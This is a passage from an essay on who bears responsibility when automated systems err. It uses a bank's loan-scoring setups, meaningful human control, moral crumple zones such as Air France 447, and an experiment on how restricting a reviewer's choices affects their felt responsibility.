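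A gap in blame is much easier to accept if the people harmed are compensated. The 390 people with wrong decisions include applicants who may lose a home through no fault of their own, and it would be unfair to leave them uncompensated just because everyone at the bank was careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that gaps in blame can weaken people's motivation to prevent harm and leave victims with nowhere to direct their anger, which may increase the desire for a scapegoat. A gap therefore seems acceptable only after someone has checked that the staff really were careful and has arranged compensation. The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's more recent view that closing the gap means tackling powerful companies like Google and Apple.

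### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent responsibility gaps through design. They start from "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted more than a human who presses a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

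*Tracking* means that the whole decision-making system, including its human operators, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they were different. One image classifier that failed to do this seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained it. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A credit system that refuses people with irregular pay may similarly be responding to the pattern of their payslips rather than their ability to repay.

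*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. It isn't enough for an engineer to know the system's limits and a manager to accept responsibility for its decisions, unless one of them does both.

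Setup A fails the tracking condition for wrongful refusals. If the officer notices that a refused applicant has ample savings, that is a good reason to lend, but the officer cannot approve the loan. Setup A does respond to reasons against lending, because the officer can stop a bad loan. It can also satisfy the tracing condition, despite the officer's limited power, if the officer knows how the system treats seasonal income and knows that applicants may rightly blame the officer for releasing its decisions.

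Setup C is more likely to satisfy tracking, because the officer's answers about job security and household costs change the result. But the system only responds to what the questions cover. If the applicant will inherit 50,000 euros next month and no question allows for this, the officer cannot make it count. Tracking also requires the system to use the answers in the direction the officer intended.

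Tracing may be harder in Setup C. The officer knows that applicants will hold them responsible but may not know how each answer affects the result. The provider's engineers know how the answers affect the result but may assume that lending decisions are the officer's concern. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation in the military, which they call a responsibility gap: programmers understand a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders who overestimate it. The bank could close the gap by training the officer on how the answers are used, or by appointing a product manager who understands the software and takes responsibility for its results.

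Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a good decision. Tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count, so a system that carried out a bank's unfair lending policy could satisfy it. The bank must first decide which reasons are relevant, and people may disagree about that. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Of the records it analysed, 17 used tracing and 12 used tracking.

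### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the human instead protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control, and some automatic protections stopped working. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The correct response was to lower the nose.

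The aircraft made this mistake harder to correct. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and at one point one of them pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

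The official French report described several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but hadn't yet done so on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice for this emergency.

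Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. So they could deserve some blame and still have received too much. Calling someone a moral crumple zone requires first working out how much control and knowledge they had. Otherwise, any guilty operator could claim to be one.

Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't tell from the machine that anything was wrong, and most of the investigation had taken place before the public heard about the case. The blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident in which the operator seemed to have control. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

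If she is right, how an error becomes known could affect who gets blamed at the bank. Reporters covering one family that lost its home would focus on the officer who clicked "refuse", while an audit that found 500 wrong decisions in a month would draw attention to the system.

### When it helps to name a responsible person

There is still a good argument for naming someone as responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, attentive and skilled. If nobody is named as responsible for a refusal, the officer may stop opening files even when there is time to read them.

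The incentive works if the named person can prevent more harm by taking more care. An officer with the full file, three minutes and the power to approve can respond to the threat of blame by reading more closely. An officer with 57.6 seconds can read one file more closely only by taking time from other applicants, and may instead protect themselves by refusing doubtful cases. In these conditions, Elish's concern is stronger than the incentive argument.

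The bank could keep the incentive by also naming the manager who sets the workload, since that person can change it. It would need to measure the results, for example by planting errors, or the manager would be responsible for failures nobody could see.

Creating an incentive is a reason to assign someone a duty beforehand, but it doesn't by itself justify blaming them afterwards. Punishing an officer who couldn't have found an error might frighten other officers into working harder, but it would still be unfair.

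### How people assign blame, and how they should

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how a system that restricts a reviewer's choices affects the reviewer's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants watched a video, then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six listed actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

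The simulated AI left the correct action available in each of the first nine emergencies, but in the last one every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

People with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly from each other. People with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. They made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, but having two or four actions instead of six didn't significantly improve accuracy. Participants rejected all the available actions in under 2% of decisions.

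Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. The paper's abstract says the same about ratings of the AI's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But their participants had no meaningful choice in the crash they were rating, because the drone would have crashed whichever action they picked. Participants with two or more actions felt more responsible than those with one because they appeared to have a choice, although they had no more control over the outcome.

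A company could exploit this. If the bank gave its officer a second button that never changed the result, the officer might feel responsible for refusals they couldn't prevent. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that oversight based on them is neither effective nor morally responsible.

They also suggest that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because participants held it as responsible as its developer. But participants rated the statement that the system "was responsible for the crash", and someone could agree with that in the sense in which ice was responsible for a plane crash, without thinking the AI deserved blame.

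The participants weren't trained overseers, and the drone wasn't real. Participants judged only themselves, the AI and its developer, not the organisation that employed the reviewer, so the experiment can't show whether people overlook a manager who set an impossible workload. It also doesn't show how outsiders judge a reviewer, which was tested in the experiment where mock jurors judged a radiologist.

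Both experiments show how people assign responsibility, which can differ from how they should. The officer may feel terrible about a refusal they could not have recognised as wrong, while the manager feels nothing because they never saw the file. To decide who deserves blame, an investigator would still have to establish what each could have known and changed.
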